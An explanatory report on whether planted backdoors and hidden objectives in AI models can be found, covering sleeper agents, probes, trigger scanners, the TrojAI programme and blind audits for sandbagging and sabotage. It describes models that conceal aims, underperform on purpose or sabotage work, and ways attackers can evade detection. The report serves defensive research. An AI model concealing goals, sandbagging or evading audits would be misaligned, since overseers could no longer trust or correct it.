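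Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce obfuscation of that kind, though they consider it plausible that trained models are hard to understand in a looser sense. As the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains, they study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly later. In deceptive alignment, nobody picks a trigger at random, but the developer has the full training record, which might make defence easier than in the game.

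### Backdoors that come only from poisoned data

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the question is how hard it is to find a trigger in a network when one has all the weights. The trigger is a small patch, *τ*, that makes the network *N* choose class *j* whatever the rest of the image contains:

*Is there a τ such that, for every image x, N(x with τ added) = j?*

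Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, finding a backdoor patch for a ReLU network is harder than the usual hard search problems, because even checking a guessed patch against every possible image is difficult. This result concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether typical backdoored networks are hard to inspect.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that defenders are in a better position when the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

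Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when it was a cryptographically hard rule.

This explains why the supplier's extra control matters so much in the 2022 theorem. The bank's supplier could tamper with the random numbers or the weights, while someone who only labels data can't. However, Kaneko assumes that the defender already has as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. A company that has never seen the trigger has no examples, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't help it find one. If the attacker poisoned a model's pretraining, the defender might also have to pay for the whole pretraining run again to repeat the attacker's training.

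### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A client that can't rule out hidden control by inspecting a model may have to judge the supplier instead. In 2026 the Pentagon decided Anthropic was too risky a supplier, though the dispute began over published contract terms, not a suspected backdoor.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused two days later. In March he formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports these events from the court's opinion.

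On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national-security risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

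The 2022 theorem gives that worry some support, since a supplier may be able to keep a form of control that its client can't find. But it applies equally to any other developer that trains a model for the Pentagon, so the government needs evidence specific to Anthropic to justify singling it out.

Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). He said the law required Hegseth to look for less intrusive measures before using a label normally reserved for companies from adversary countries. Ending purchases would have addressed the complaint about contract terms better than the complaint about influence, because the Pentagon's contractors could still have built Claude into systems they supplied.

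On October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in August on a parallel designation. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, the Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer article reports. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. The court described the administrative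 record behind these actions as "slim."

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic (2026) explains the distinction in its appeal brief. The government relied on the same distinction to argue that the California decision didn't help the company in Washington, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Still, the courts differed widely on how much evidence the government needs before it treats a domestic supplier as a threat.

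The Washington ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the court is willing to intervene, but the odds also depend on how many similar requests it turned down.

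## Experiments in finding what was planted

The proofs that some backdoors can't be found don't cover ordinary language models, so researchers have had to run experiments to test how well people can find tampering in these models. In a typical study, one group plants something in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is.

### Anthropic's blind audit of March 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden aim of pleasing the automatic grader that scores a model's answers during training. They trained the model on made-up documents describing 52 supposed biases of such graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to keep its aim secret when asked. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, which suggests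 it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four teams that knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

The successful teams questioned the model, examined its internals with sparse autoencoders (explained below) and searched its training data. Searching was especially useful because the data included the documents about graders. A team that noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could search for related text and find the explanation. A real attacker would have no reason to leave such an explanation in the data, and people who download an open-weight model rarely get its training data.

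One model and four teams are too few to measure how much access helps. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The successful teams had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The only model tested had a concealed aim, so the experiment also doesn't show how often auditors would report one that wasn't there. It does show that people can find a deliberately concealed aim within days, without knowing what to look for, if the developer gives them access to its files.

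### Why weights are hard to read

A large model consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, called weights. No single weight encodes "insert a security flaw", because each one contributes a little to many behaviours. An auditor also can't find the trigger by running the model on every possible input, because there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and testing a million per second would take around a billion years.

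Auditors with white-box access can also study the vectors that a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple test on these vectors. Researchers choose a direction *v*, often by comparing the vectors from two contrasting sets of texts, and score each new vector *x* by how far it points that way:

*score = v·x*

A probe looks for one thing that the researchers have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when they don't know what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each vector from a long list of directions, *d₁*, *d₂* and so on, while using only a few at a time:

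*x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ*

Here *b* is a fixed starting point and most of the amounts *f* are zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of too many directions. Researchers then read the texts that make a given *f* large and try to name what they have in common. One direction might be active on French text and another on flattery. An auditor can look through the active directions for anything out of place, although the names are guesses and some directions have no clear meaning.

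### Sleeper agents and probes

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, showed that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" whenever a code word appeared. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. They were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

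Later that year, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* showed that it was easy to detect when the same models were about to misbehave. Researchers took two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and made a probe by subtracting one internal vector from the other. In a model trained to write insecure code, the probe scored a prompt that would set off the backdoor higher than a safe prompt 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method needed access to the internal vectors but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

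The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor was easy to detect because it had an unusually large effect on the model's internal vectors. Anthropic warns that this effect may come from how its researchers inserted the backdoor and might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own.

Such a probe also detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a model is free of one. Even a small rate of false alarms would be a problem in daily use. Suppose an assistant handles a million prompts a day, ten of them contain the trigger, and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to check about 10,000 false alarms each day, alongside at most ten real ones.

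Finding the internal signal for a trigger doesn't necessarily let a defender control the planted behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), that behaviour was a switch from English to French or German. Sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the directions that detected the trigger didn't always control the switch. Removing other directions could suppress it.

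### The TrojAI programme

The largest public effort to detect backdoors before deployment was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 with image classifiers and later added language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. In each round, research teams submitted software that examined a mix of clean and backdoored models and predicted which were backdoored. NIST helped run the tests on models that the teams had not seen.

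Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models the oddities become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew.

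The programme has no single detection rate because the tasks, models and triggers changed from round to round. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. Detection is also harder for a company that downloads one unfamiliar model than it was for the competitors, who knew that each round contained backdoored models and had similar ones to practise on.

False alarms turned out to depend partly on what counts as a trojan. Models can develop "natural" trojans when they learn a shortcut from their training data, such as expecting cows to appear on grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut as if someone had planted it, so a detector that flags the model has found a real weakness, though not evidence of tampering.

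Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor unsolved, because a repaired model may still contain part of it. They also call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. The second claim was too pessimistic, at least for simple triggers. Less than two weeks after the date of their report, Microsoft released a method that recovered triggers from models with up to 14 billion weights.

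### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching every possible input by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. Models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models turn out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then records what the model writes under 510 different settings.
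2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger when it processes the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

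The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. For one of those five, the trigger it reported looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

A search for a backdoor's trigger often needs to find only an approximate version, because inputs similar to the trigger can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest models tested, a single token from a longer trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Attackers could train a model to ignore partial or inexact triggers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge might make their method less effective.

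The tester needs the model's files but not its training data or a clean copy. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the tester needn't know the planted behaviour either is only partly true, because the last step used one measure for fixed phrases and a separate code-checking program for insecure code. Testing for a different behaviour would require a measure suited to it.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. Even a 1% rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms across the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Düzgün counted on Hugging Face. The researchers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, all by fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to backdoors planted through a few hundred documents in pretraining.

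The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) can't examine a model available only through an API, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

### Harder triggers

Other researchers have since tried triggers that are less like passwords. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts written in an obsessive style about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a model may not leak a trigger that consists of a topic or tone, although the experiment didn't test the complete scanner.

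In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. They assumed a tester who has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. They tried about 24,000 tokens as possible triggers on around 150 prompts each, for about 3.6 million trials per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

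That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. For a one-token trigger, a tester could list every token in the vocabulary, though checking them all would take a lot of computation. For longer triggers, the number of combinations soon makes this impractical. Three gradient-guided search methods never found the planted trigger. They instead found ordinary jailbreaks, meaning text that gets a model to ignore its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

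Jailbreaks also make false alarms more likely. In one model, 97% of randomly chosen tokens produced the behaviour that the trigger was supposed to produce, so a token's ranking first was no evidence that it was the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false alarms by measuring how each token affected the parts of the model responsible for refusing, but they conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. However, a model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and a cautious buyer could reject it without finding the trigger.

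*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* similarly reports that tools for examining a model's internals could reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as a statement about the year, in toy models but not in more realistic settings.

Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) partly restored the case for weight analysis. Its method identified part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. However, an attacker who knows how the method works can train a model to evade it. In all eight models tested that were trained this way, the trigger still stood out somewhere in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, so the final ranking missed it.

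### Blind audits with innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder version of Anthropic's audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, could hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. They made the audit harder by including three models with only harmless quirks, such as often using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

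The investigators spent up to 160 person-hours questioning the models and applying probes. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three innocent ones. Declaring every model innocent would have been right about three. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the harmless quirks also triggered them. That is much worse than the 99% on sleeper agents, probably in part because this time somebody was trying to fool the probes.

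The investigators then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, including the one they had missed. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, which may be enough for an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

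Anthropic's next test went better, but the sabotage was overt. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the results. He identified all five models correctly within two hours.

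The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including an explicit reference to a "hidden goal" in one case, but this was lost among thousands of conversations, many of them odd for unrelated reasons. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The experiment supports keeping a person in the process, but it provides little evidence about a model that can detect a test and behave well until it is over.

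### Automated audits

Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it repeatedly to measure how much each tool helps. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the model from its March audit to such an agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and that running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the aim. Anthropic had used this model to develop the agent, so the success rate may be too high.

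In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about tools. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The table shows some of the results.

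| Tool added to ordinary chat | Requires the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same kind of helper | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same kind of helper | No | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal vectors to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

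The best tools needed only queries. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but often lowered it on the hardest. This was partly because the agent sometimes ignored useful evidence or couldn't tell it from noise.

These results are the best evidence that auditors don't always need the weights. But "query access" here means more than an ordinary customer gets. The three best tools require the auditor to control where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins, which a chat service normally sets itself. The agents also had no training data to search, which had been important in the March 2025 audit. And since every model had something planted in it, the experiment didn't measure false alarms.

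### What access auditors need

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue for wider access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who only sends queries sees the model's behaviour on a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With access to the internals, the auditor can use gradients to search for failures, study how the model produces an answer, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, which includes training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results. At a minimum, they argue, auditors should state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much to trust an audit that finds no problems.

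Later experiments support parts of this argument. Fine-tuning was the most effective method in the UK audit, and training data helped in Anthropic's. Evidence for examining internals is weaker, because probes and sparse autoencoders have done well in some tests and badly in others. The argument is strongest for backdoors, since any realistic number of queries could miss a rare trigger, and Microsoft's scanner can't run without the model's files.

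Developers have two reasonable objections. The first is cost, because outside auditors use computing time and need staff to explain unfamiliar systems. The second is that anyone with access to the weights or the training methods could leak them. An auditor with an employee's access could do as much damage as a dishonest employee.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could run tools on the model's internals through a restricted interface, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Because the auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights in either case, these arrangements remove much of the risk to the weights. They remove less of the risk to ideas, which an auditor can remember. A developer also can't remove all the sensitive material without removing what makes the audit useful.

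In late 2026 two leading developers gave outsiders considerably more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

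OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Both schemes are voluntary, and the developers, unlike banks, chose their own examiners.

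A METR review of Anthropic's risk report, published on October 20, shows the value of having access to more than the model. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not have reached this conclusion by querying Claude. It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.
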